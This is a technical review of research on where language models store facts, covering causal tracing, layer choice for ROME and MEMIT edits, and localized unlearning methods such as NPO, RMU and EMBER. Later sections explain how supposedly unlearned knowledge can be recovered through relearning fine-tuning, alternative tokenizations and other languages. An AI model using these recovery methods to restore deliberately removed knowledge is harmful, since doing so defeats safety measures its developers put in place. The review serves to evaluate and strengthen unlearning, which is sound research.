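Fact Forcing showed the clearest link between tracing and editing, and the other tasks help explain why. Tracing Reversal and Fact Amplification aim for different answers but gave similar results, so the choice of answer is not the cause. Fact Erasure and Fact Amplification also gave similar results, although one makes the same answer less likely and the other makes it more likely, so the direction of the edit is not the cause either. The remaining difference is that Fact Forcing uses a noised name. When the name is intact, the model still recalls the fact in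 its usual way, and the edit has to compete with that recall or add to it. When the name is noised, much of the information used for recall is missing and the edit has to supply it, as restoring an activation does.

Even here the link is weak. The gain was about 3 points with fine-tuning, but only 0.3 with ROME and 0.9 with MEMIT. Always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than following the traces. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, because users don't ask about noised names.

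### Overriding a fact from another layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute. For example, a large enough addition to the residual stream at layer 6 could outweigh what layers 16 to 20 add. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left this as a hypothesis and noted a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so where information enters the stream ought to matter.

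ROME's equations show that an edit doesn't need a stored fact to work on. Take a layer whose weight matrix $W$ is zero, so that it returns nothing for any subject. The update then becomes

$$\hat{W} = \frac{v_*\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

and $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, exactly as before. The edit needs only a key that distinguishes the subject from others and a value that later layers will turn into the new answer. ROME searches for that value while the rest of the model is running normally, so the search automatically finds one strong enough to outweigh the old fact, wherever the old fact comes from.

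In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a similar mechanism in trained models. An MLP layer's internal activations have more dimensions than its output, so the output matrix ignores many directions. Activations along one of these ignored directions may still differ between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Activations along another direction may be able to change the answer but normally be the same for both landmarks. When an intervention combines the two directions, the difference along the first changes the activation along the second, and the layer then affects an answer it previously played no part in.

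Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening along a single direction. Without the ignored part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. In a task that involved choosing the right name from two, they found such misleading directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned information, so finding a direction that controls the answer is not evidence that the layer stores it.

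These results show that ROME can succeed at a layer that doesn't hold the fact, but they don't prove that the layers in question contribute nothing. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could contain two real contributions that normally cancel out, though they think this is probably uncommon.

Edited models provide more direct evidence that edits override stored facts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that the original facts remain encoded after ROME and MEMIT edits, and that these edits work by drawing excessive attention to the edited content. A sparse mask trained on a small set of edits restored the original answers for other edited facts too, which would not have been possible if the edits had replaced the stored facts.

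### One layer for many facts

Tracing is still the usual first step in choosing where to edit, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, traces each model separately because the best range of layers differs between models. Even training the same model to follow instructions can move the tracing peak, which shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 in Qwen3.

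Hase and colleagues' result doesn't rule out this use of tracing, because traces of single facts can be uninformative while their average still points to a good region of the model. The evidence on averages is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares average traces with average editing success across layers, and the two correlations mentioned earlier are nearly perfect in LLaDA and weak in Dream. An error in the tracing is unlikely to explain the weak correlation in Dream, because two other localization methods agreed with tracing almost perfectly there (.98 each). The traces faded after the early-to-middle layers, but edits continued to work well beyond them.

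The same study does support using tracing to choose which token to edit. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, where the traces were strongest, and much worse at tokens after it.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) skipped localization and looked for good editing layers by trying them all. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, they define a golden layer as a fixed layer that works about as well across a set of facts as choosing the best layer for each fact. They tested three models on five datasets with R-ROME, a version of ROME designed to be more stable over successive edits. Their main measure was rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

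The best single layer scored above 0.95 in most of the fifteen combinations, and in five it was statistically indistinguishable from choosing a layer for each fact. The gaps between the two approaches were larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical sentences. The table shows the WikiBio results, including those for a gradient method that Datta and colleagues developed to avoid the exhaustive search.

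| Rewrite accuracy on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| Best single layer, by exhaustive search | 0.826 | 0.991 | 0.854 |
| Layer chosen by gradients | 0.748 | 0.956 | 0.812 |
| Layer chosen by tracing | 0.689 | 0.882 | 0.682 |

The first row is an upper bound that no editor could reach in practice, because it takes the best result for each fact after all the results are known. In GPT-2 XL, editing at a single well-chosen layer closed about two-thirds of the gap between tracing and that upper bound.

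The best layer to edit depends on more than the model. In GPT-2 XL, the best layer for rewrite accuracy was between 15 and 19 on every dataset, but in Gemma 3 it ranged from 13 to 35. Choosing the layer on one dataset and using it on another lowered the score by only about 0.02 on average, but in the worst case the score on WikiBio fell from 0.852 to 0.681. The best layer also depends on the measure. For GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, it was layer 19 for rewrite accuracy, layer 37 for the average of all measures, and layer 47, the last one, for leaving other facts unchanged. The last layer probably does well on that measure because edits there have little effect on anything.

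### Choosing the layer by gradients

Datta and colleagues' method, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), makes no edits. It takes a sample of facts and calculates two gradients for the weights of each layer. One gradient, $g_L$, shows how small changes to layer $L$ would affect the model's error on the old answer, and the other, $g'_L$, does the same for the new answer. The layer's score is their inner product, summed over the sample, and LGA picks the layer with the highest score after discarding outliers:

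$$\phi_L = g_L^{\top} g'_L$$

The justification starts from the size of the weight change that an edit needs. To a first approximation, reducing the error on the new answer by $\delta$ takes a change of at least $\delta/\|g'_L\|$. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so $\phi_L \le \|g_L\|\,\|g'_L\|$. If $G$ is the longest old-answer gradient in any layer and $\phi_L$ is positive, it follows that

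$$\frac{\delta}{\|g'_L\|} \le \frac{\delta\, G}{\phi_L}$$

A high score therefore guarantees that a small change is enough, and smaller changes should disturb less of the model's other knowledge.

This argument doesn't explain why the old answer should matter, because the size of the smallest change depends only on $g'_L$. Suppose two layers both have $g'_L = (3,0)$, but the old answer's gradient is $(2,0)$ in one and $(0,2)$ in the other. Their scores are 6 and 0, but both layers need a change of the same size. The experiments are also inconclusive. On WikiBio, a simpler rule that used only the new answer's gradient scored 0.406 in GPT-2 XL, far below LGA's 0.748, but it matched LGA exactly in the other two models.

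LGA's advantage over tracing is also smaller on other datasets than on WikiBio. In GPT-2 XL, the layers it selected improved the overall score by about 2 per cent on average across datasets and editing methods. Its clearest benefit is speed, since it ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than the exhaustive search.

In the same experiments, tracing did better than choosing layers at random in GPT-2 XL. On reworded questions from the ZSRE dataset, the model scored 0.592 with random layers, 0.747 with the traced layer and 0.815 with the layer LGA chose. But in Gemma 3, the traced layer did worse on rewordings than random ones (0.704 against 0.769). The random figures are averages over only three layers, so they are rough.

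The choice of layers sometimes makes little difference. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three rules for choosing layers in Gemma 3, using an editing method based on a trained auxiliary network. Success on the edited inputs was 94.8 per cent with the last three layers, 95.2 with the traced layers and 96.0 when the method chose layers separately for each input.

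### A place to write and a place of storage

Golden layers show that some layers are good places to write, but not that models store their facts in one or two layers. A simpler explanation is that a ROME edit needs a layer that meets two conditions. The last token of the name must already carry enough information to identify the subject, which may rule out very early layers, where the model has not yet combined the parts of a name. Later attention heads must also carry the new value from that token to the end of the prompt. This rules out the last layer, since no attention follows it, and would explain why ROME failed at layer 28 of GPT-J.

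Both conditions depend on how a model processes names in general, so the same layers can work for editing most facts, wherever the model stores them. Gradients are no better as evidence of where a fact is stored. The gradient for the matrix that ROME edits depends on the subject's key and on how later layers respond to a change in the matrix's output, so it can be large even if the matrix contains only zeros.

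Tracing may still help show where knowledge is stored when it compares broad kinds of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules that the model could express as a formula, a description or a worked instance. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions peaked at layers 2 to 4 and instances at layers 13 to 15, so the method edits the two ranges separately. One edit may therefore not cover every form of a rule, although a peak alone can't show that the knowledge is absent from other layers.

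*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited facts survive later fine-tuning less well than facts learned in pretraining. Edited facts last longer if the fine-tuning avoids the edited layer, but the choice of layers matters less for pretrained facts. The suggested reason is that an edit sits in the layer that the editor changed, while pretraining spreads a fact over several layers. If so, later training can erase a correction more easily than the fact it was meant to replace.

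## Does knowing the location help unlearning?

An edit can succeed far from where a model stores a fact, because it only has to outweigh the old answer. Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from the weights, so knowing which weights hold it should help more. Two studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found that training exactly the weights that held the knowledge was no better than training random ones. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that training the layers where the model looks up a fact made a change much harder to get around than training the layers with the largest effect on the model's answer.

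### How unlearning objectives work

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model with a loss that falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, often with a second term that protects the retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimising the log-probability of the answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}\,[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the answer's probability long after the model has stopped giving that answer, which can damage the model's other abilities.

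Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let $r$ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss is

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Lee and colleagues used, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is 100 times less likely, and to 0.02 once it is 10,000 times less likely. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

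RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) ignores the answer and scrambles the model's internal representations at a chosen layer $\ell$:

$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\left\|h^{(\ell)}(t) - c\,u\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}(t)$ is the residual stream at token $t$, $|x|$ is the number of tokens, $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ is a constant. If training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless vector for every text in the forget set. Fine-tuning can undo this fairly easily. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that an RMU model regained the knowledge in one-seventh as many fine-tuning steps as a model whose training had confined that knowledge from the start.

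Researchers can use any of these objectives to train either the whole model or only a chosen part of it, with the other weights frozen. Training only a part is called localized unlearning, and its supporters expect it to do less damage to unrelated knowledge.

### Random weights against chosen ones

Lee and colleagues mainly used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictitious authors. Since these authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning on this dataset, and researchers can build a comparison model trained without the facts in question. A tenth of the pairs formed the forget set and the rest formed the retain set. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

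The unit of localization was the value vector, a single row of the matrix $V$ in an MLP layer. Three existing methods ranked all the value vectors by their relevance to the forget set:

- Activations looks at how strongly the model uses each vector while it produces the answer.
- MemFlex picks vectors with a large gradient on the forget set that points in a different direction from their gradient on the retain set.
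- WAGLE estimates how much each vector contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interference with the retain set.

MemFlex and WAGLE originally chose other kinds of units, so Lee and colleagues adapted them to rank value vectors. They then applied NPO to the top 10 per cent of vectors from each ranking and to a random 10 per cent.

The results are hard to compare because a model that forgets more usually also retains less. A method can look better just because of when its training stopped, so Lee and colleagues used two measures that account for this trade-off.

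The first measure builds on extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest:

$$ES = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

where $k$ is the length of the shortest sufficient beginning and $|y|$ the length of the whole answer. If a model needs 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. Lee and colleagues took the weights before and after unlearning and mixed them in different proportions, in steps of 5 per cent, which gave a series of models with more and more forgetting. For each one they plotted retention (extraction strength on the retain set) against forgetting (1 minus extraction strength on the forget set). AUES is the area under this curve. A model that started with perfect recall and lost one point of retention for every point of forgetting would score 0.5.

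The second measure, MU95, is the forget quality when the model's general usefulness has dropped to 95 per cent of its original level. TOFU measures forget quality with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's behaviour on the forget set with that of a model that never trained on it. The score is the logarithm of the test's p-value, so it is strongly negative when the models clearly differ and close to zero when there is little evidence of a difference.

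| Weights trained | Llama AUES | Llama MU95 | OLMo AUES | OLMo MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors did best in every column, although their lead over WAGLE in Llama's AUES is within the variation between random draws. WAGLE did no better when Lee and colleagues selected 5 per cent of the vectors, replaced NPO with RMU, or restored WAGLE's original procedure of ranking individual weights. In each case, its AUES was within about 0.005 of random selection's and its MU95 was worse.

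The vectors chosen by Activations or WAGLE probably had more influence on the forget set than random vectors did. Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each selection until forgetting was nearly complete, and random vectors needed a rate six times as high. But changing the chosen vectors apparently did at least as much damage to the retain set as changing random ones.

### Facts taught to a known place

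Existing localization methods may simply fail to find the right weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the knowledge was:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, updating all the weights. The result is the ideal outcome of unlearning, because it never saw the forget set.
2. They chose a random 10 per cent of the value vectors as the target region and trained the model on the forget set, updating only this region. Everything the model learned from the forget set was therefore there.
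3. They chose another random 10 per cent from outside the target region.
4. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by updating only the target region and once by updating only the other region.

The experiment covered both models and four objectives: NPO, RMU, a weighted form of gradient ascent, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know" to the old answer. Using two measures for each gave 16 comparisons, each averaged over five choices of regions. The target region did better in nine and the other region in seven. With NPO, for example, the AUES in Llama was 0.619 for the target region and 0.625 for the other region, and in OLMo it was 0.639 and 0.638. None of the differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). A test on made-up personal records such as phone numbers gave a similar result (0.482 against 0.473).

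A high p-value doesn't show that the two regions perform equally well. The AUES results varied little between runs, so any advantage for the target region on that measure is probably small. MU95 is much noisier. For NPO in Llama, the target region scored −8.56 and the other region −9.45, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.9, so the noise could hide a real advantage. Even a score of −8.56 means that the test easily distinguished the unlearned model from one that had never seen the facts, so none of the objectives worked well in either region at this level of usefulness.

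Lee and colleagues considered whether objectives based on the final answer might be too vague to benefit from a known location. In another experiment on Llama, they trained each MLP layer's output to match its output in the model from step 1. The other region could reproduce these outputs about as well as the target region.

One reason is that an MLP layer adds its value vectors together. Suppose a vector in the target region has learned $(3,0)$ and its key matches with strength 2, so it adds $(6,0)$ to the stream. If another key in the same layer matches with strength 3, adding $(-2,0)$ to its value cancels this contribution. Both regions were scattered across the model, and a typical input activates many keys in each layer, so it is easy to find vectors that can cancel the contribution. The learned $(3,0)$ remains in the weights, as in the earlier example where an edit wrote −9 onto one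 of two paths.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only MLP layers, not attention, and that training a fact into a fixed set of weights is artificial, so the result may not hold for models whose training updated every weight. They chose to train 10 per cent of the vectors partly to limit this problem, because a model could learn the forget set about as well that way as by training all its weights.

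### Looking a fact up and extracting it

Guo and colleagues worked with facts that models learned in pretraining. Their account of recall, which resembles Meng and colleagues', has two stages. In the first, fact lookup, early MLP layers add a property, such as "basketball" for LeBron James, to the residual stream at the subject's name. In the second, fact extraction, later attention heads and MLP layers turn that property into the answer at the end of the prompt.

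If training changes only the extraction stage, "basketball" is still in the stream, and other heads may extract it when the model is asked a different question. A change to the lookup stage should affect every kind of question, because the extraction routes branch off after it. In this account, lookup is much closer to a bottleneck than extraction is.

Causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of it, rank components by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues call these methods output tracing and suspected that they favour components involved in extraction. Both methods did mostly select MLP layers after the lookup stage in Gemma 7B, but causal tracing selected some of the lookup layers in Gemma 2 9B.

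Guo and colleagues used two methods to find the lookup layers directly. In one, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. The accuracy of these probes rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. A sharp rise means that the model is adding the sport to the residual stream, so they treated the MLPs in these layers as the lookup site. They left out some attention heads in the same range that also affected how the model represented the sport.

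Probes of this kind need a few fixed categories, which the CounterFact facts don't have. There Guo and colleagues used path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output for the whole of the rest of the model, so its effect mixes everything the component influences. Path patching replaces the output only as one chosen receiver reads it, and all the other components still get the original. The search worked backwards from the answer:

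1. Patch the direct path from each head and MLP layer to the model's final output, and measure how much the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one changes. Components with a large direct effect make up the extraction stage.
2. Patch the paths from each MLP layer to those extraction components, and measure the same gap. Layers whose effect passes through the extraction stage are the lookup site.

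An early MLP layer that adds information about the sport at the athlete's name has little direct effect on the output, but the extraction heads depend on that information, so the layer shows up in step 2 and not in step 1.

### Harder tests for the changed facts

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected components, with the same number of trainable weights for the lookup, output-tracing and random selections. In one experiment, they trained the model to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly, first in the format used in training and then on multiple-choice questions with four sports as options. The last column gives its MMLU score.

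| Components trained | Basketball players, training format (%) | Basketball players, multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Unlearning guided by attribution patching completely removed the answer in the training format, but the model still picked the right sport in about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. After training on the lookup layers, it picked the right sport in 11 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because all the players in the forget set had the same answer and the model could score this low just by avoiding "basketball".

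A second experiment is harder to pass this way. Guo and colleagues taught the models false sports for 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports. Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions more often than other edits did, by more than 40 percentage points. On CounterFact, lookup edits again did best in the multiple-choice format, and they caused slightly less damage to similar facts. They also did best on rewordings, except when the facts came in successive batches, where edits to random components did better.

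Guo and colleagues tested relearning with Deeb and Roger's held-out design, retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information in models edited by output tracing, but only about 20 per cent in those edited at the lookup layers. The test separated the editing methods only on this task. When all the players of one sport had the same new answer, every model relearned everything, because the true answer for half the players was also the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7 per cent, whichever components were edited.

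To look for hidden knowledge, Guo and colleagues trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After output-tracing edits, probes in the early layers still recovered the true sport almost perfectly. After lookup edits, the probes recovered the true sport least often, and the new sport appeared earlier and more consistently.

The probe result partly follows from the experiment's design. If an edit changes only later layers, the activations in the early layers stay the same, so a probe there must still find the old answer. The lookup layers for this dataset were also chosen using probes. The multiple-choice and relearning results are stronger evidence because they don't share this circularity.

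Guo and colleagues also tested where training tends to make changes when it isn't restricted to particular components. They trained masks that set about 6 million weights to zero, instead of updating the weights. For CounterFact edits, the unrestricted mask removed 1.3 per cent of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.10 per cent of those in the lookup layers. This supports the idea that training on the answer tends to break the extraction stage and leave the stored fact intact. The evidence is clear only for attention heads, since the mask removed similar shares of the extraction MLPs (0.12 per cent) and the lookup MLPs. When masks were the same size, edits restricted to the lookup site were still the most robust to multiple-choice questions.

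### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared the target region with other weights of the same kind, spread over the same layers. Guo and colleagues mainly compared the lookup layers with the locations chosen by causal tracing and with training the whole model. In the basketball experiment, 19.6 per cent of the multiple-choice answers remained intact after training the whole model, compared with 11 per cent for the lookup layers and 84.9 per cent for the causal tracing locations. Most of the difference is therefore between causal tracing and the other two methods, which is stronger evidence that a bad location hurts unlearning than that a good one helps.

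Guo and colleagues also used weak random baselines. They tuned the learning rate separately for lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, then reused one of these rates for the random selections. Training random components barely changed the answers about basketball players even in the training format, perhaps because the reused rate was too low. In the relearning test, however, Guo and colleagues describe random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model as "competitive" with the lookup layers. In Gemma 2 9B, all of these except the random components also did about as well as the lookup layers in the probe test.

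The studies also tested different kinds of location. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, both regions were scattered over all layers, so almost every vector in the target region had others at the same stage of the computation that could cancel it. Guo and colleagues varied the stage itself. The choice of layer may matter a great deal even if the choice of weights within a layer hardly matters. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, is consistent with this. It applied NPO to MLP layers that causal tracing had ranked highest, and only training these layers produced substantial forgetting with good retention. Training random layers also reduced the model's knowledge of the forget set, but only when retention collapsed too. The result also shows that output tracing can sometimes pick useful layers for unlearning.

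The facts in Lee and colleagues' controlled test may not have had a separate lookup stage. The model learned them in a short period of training and stored them in vectors spread from the first layer to the last, some of which may have pushed the output directly towards the answer. The model recalls a fact from pretraining through stages that it also uses for thousands of other facts. If knowing a fact's location helps only because of these shared stages, an experiment that puts facts in random places would not detect the benefit.

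Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also chose where facts were stored, but varied the kind of weights. They taught Qwen2.5 7B invented facts either through its ordinary weights or through LoRA, a small set of extra weights added for fine-tuning. Their localization score identified the route almost perfectly (0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but unlearning worked better in the weights that stored the fact for only 17 of 36 facts. This doesn't necessarily mean that location is useless, because unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were stored. If half the facts were in LoRA, that alone would make the storage location the better place to unlearn about half the time. The experiment shows that how easily weights can be trained can matter more than whether they hold the fact.

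The studies also used different objectives. Lee and colleagues made the old answer less likely, while Guo and colleagues usually taught a false one. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* suggests that teaching false facts might remove information better, because the model could no longer distinguish true facts from false ones. This might explain why even the baselines in Guo and colleagues' study resisted relearning fairly well. It can't explain the gap between lookup and output tracing, because both used the same false answers.

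### Outputs and what remains in the weights

The most important difference is probably that both measures, AUES and MU95, depend only on the model's outputs. When Lee and colleagues trained the other region, they kept the target region frozen. All the weights that had learned the forget set therefore kept their values, and the model can only have masked the knowledge. This condition still scored as high on both measures as training the target region, so the measures evidently can't distinguish masking from removal.

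A model can score well on output tests of unlearning and still retain what it was meant to forget. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers whose accuracy on the forgotten examples had dropped to about 50 per cent. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contained none of those examples, restored that accuracy to nearly 100 per cent.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, ran a test of this kind on knowledge whose location they knew. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, three in the forget set and three in the retain set. Training on a group's details could change only that group's own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then compared AlphaEdit, MemFlex, SimNPO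 and OracleGrad. OracleGrad combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and uses the known location to change only the weights that learned the forget set.

Boglioni and colleagues measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right region scores higher for targeted change than one outside it. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, barely above chance, and OracleGrad scored 0.915. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about other people and checked how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many profiles, SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

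This is the best evidence that knowing the exact weights can help prevent recovery, but it is limited. SimNPO, despite its poor precision, resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for the numerical details. The two methods also differed in their objectives and in how many weights they could change. There was no control that trained a random region of the same size with the same objective, so it is unclear how much of OracleGrad's advantage came from changing the right weights.

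Qian and colleagues tested random selection on LACUNA's 7-billion-parameter model, but they selected whole columns of an MLP matrix. They scored each method by forgetting minus side effects and did not run a relearning test. Random selection came ninth of ten methods with NPO and last with SimNPO. On their version of TOFU, it came third with both objectives, ahead of MemFlex and WAGLE. This TOFU result agrees with Lee and colleagues.

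The LACUNA ranking is weaker evidence for localization than it appears, because the winning methods can't have won by finding the columns that stored the knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues had spread each group's weights at random over individual entries, so every column contained about the same share of them. The winning methods must have detected something else, such as how strongly each column affects the answers. The rankings also changed with the objective. The best method with NPO fell to eighth with SimNPO, and the eighth rose to second.

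### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained a known region and an equally large random region with the same objective and then tested both for relearning. Lee and colleagues had suitable regions but measured only outputs. Boglioni and colleagues had a known location and a recovery test but no random region. Guo and colleagues had relearning tests and random baselines, but they had to infer where the facts were and did not tune the baselines separately.

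Adding a relearning test to Lee and colleagues' experiment would fill the gap. After unlearning in each region, researchers would retrain the model on half of the forgotten authors and test it on the other half. Unlearning outside the target region should do badly, because the weights that learned the facts are still intact and retraining only needs to undo the mask. The result for the target region is harder to predict, since NPO could also mask the facts there instead of removing them. If the facts came back equally easily in both cases, better localization would be of little use until the objectives improved.

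## How removed knowledge survives outside the edited layers

If an edited layer is a true bottleneck, the model should no longer give the old answer, no matter how the question is asked. The most direct test is therefore to look for a way around the layer. Several studies from 2026 checked cases that standard tests leave out, such as unusual tokens and other languages, and found that much of the supposedly changed knowledge was still accessible.

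### The same words in different tokens

A model's software normally splits a text into tokens in one fixed way, but the vocabulary allows many others. For example, a name that is usually one token can also be split into two or three shorter ones. Models train on the usual split, but they can often make sense of the others. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) used these alternative splits to test six editing and unlearning methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on five models and six datasets. For each fact, they gave the changed model the same prompt in 30 random splits and counted how often the old answer returned.

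The removed knowledge returned in 38.6 per cent of cases on average, and in at least 19.7 per cent for every combination of model, method and dataset. These rates understate the problem because some splits confuse even an unedited model. In one test of MEMIT on Llama 3, 70.1 per cent of the splits produced the right answer before the edit and 43.8 per cent still did afterwards, so the edit failed for roughly three-fifths of the splits that had worked.

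One likely reason the old answer returns is that edits like ROME's change the layer's output for other keys only in proportion to their similarity to the edited key. If splitting the name into different tokens produces a key with a similarity of 0.4, the layer makes 40 per cent of the change, which may be too little to outweigh the old answer. The old answer could then be coming through the edited layer itself, so bypassing the edit this way doesn't prove that the model has a second route around the layer.

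When Baser and colleagues made further edits that included the ways of splitting the text where editing had failed, fewer splits brought back the old answer, but the edits disturbed more neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning also suppressed the old answer more thoroughly, but its side effects on related facts were 5.2 times as large. The weakness matters most for models that anyone can download, because a hosted service usually splits the text itself.

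### Knowledge in the token embeddings

Most unlearning methods change MLP layers, but a token's vector already carries information before the first layer. The vector for "wand", for example, may resemble those of other words from Harry Potter. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, developed a method called EMBER to remove this information. It describes the starting vector $e_t$ of each token $t$ as a sum of shared directions $z_i$ with weights $Y_{i,t}$, plus a remainder:

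$$e_t = \sum_i Y_{i,t}\, z_i + \varepsilon_t$$

For each direction, EMBER keeps only the largest 1 per cent of the weights, so only a small group of tokens uses each direction. It then picks the directions used mainly by tokens that appear in text about the concept and not in neutral text, and a language model checks that these tokens fit the concept. EMBER subtracts the chosen directions from the tokens' vectors. If the vector for "wand" were $3z_1 + 2z_2$, with $z_1$ shared by Harry Potter words and $z_2$ by words for sticks, subtracting $3z_1$ would leave $2z_2$. Subtracting somewhat more than the full amount often worked better.

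Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It changed at most 0.14 per cent of the vocabulary for each concept. With the layers unchanged, EMBER reduced Llama's accuracy on four-option questions about the concept to 45.8 per cent. Adding random noise to the same tokens left accuracy at 76.9 per cent, so the choice of directions mattered.

The larger effect was on relearning. After fine-tuning on a few paragraphs about the concept, Llama models unlearned with earlier methods scored between 70 and 76 per cent. Models unlearned with both EMBER and a related edit to the MLP layers scored 35 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The test can't show whether the embeddings had been the source of the recovered knowledge, or whether damaging the vectors for the concept's main words made it harder to learn from new paragraphs containing those words.

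The gains were also uneven. Adding EMBER to CRISP, a method that suppresses concept-related features in the MLP layers, lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy from 36.9 to 26.9 per cent but raised its accuracy on open-ended questions from 4.8 to 10.8 per cent. The combination did less damage to knowledge of similar topics than CRISP alone, which suggests that it altered the layers less.

Embeddings are not a bottleneck either. *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning* (2026) describes unlearning one category in a clinical text classifier. Changing only the embeddings left an F1 score of 0.276 for that category (1 is perfect recognition). Updating the output layer as well lowered it to 0.0004.

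### Other languages and the layers they share

Asking questions in another language can also recover removed knowledge. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school chemistry, history and law in seven languages, then tried to remove the chemistry. Gradient ascent on English questions, applied to all layers, cut accuracy in English from 86 to 28 per cent, but the model still answered 43 to 55 per cent of questions correctly in the other languages. Unlearning in Hindi removed the answers in Hindi and had no effect on any other language.

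MUTE tries to find layers that a multilingual model shares across languages. Earlier research suggests that the first layers process the features of each language, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that differs less between languages, and the last layers prepare text in a particular language. MUTE uses two measures to find these middle layers.

The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how a layer arranges the same set of questions in two languages. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between all pairs of questions in one language, and $L$ the same table in the other. Then

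$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC measures how closely two tables agree. The score is 1 if questions that are close together in English are equally close in Hindi. But rotating all the Hindi vectors would leave the score unchanged, so a high CKA doesn't guarantee that the languages use the same directions, which is what a change to the weights needs.

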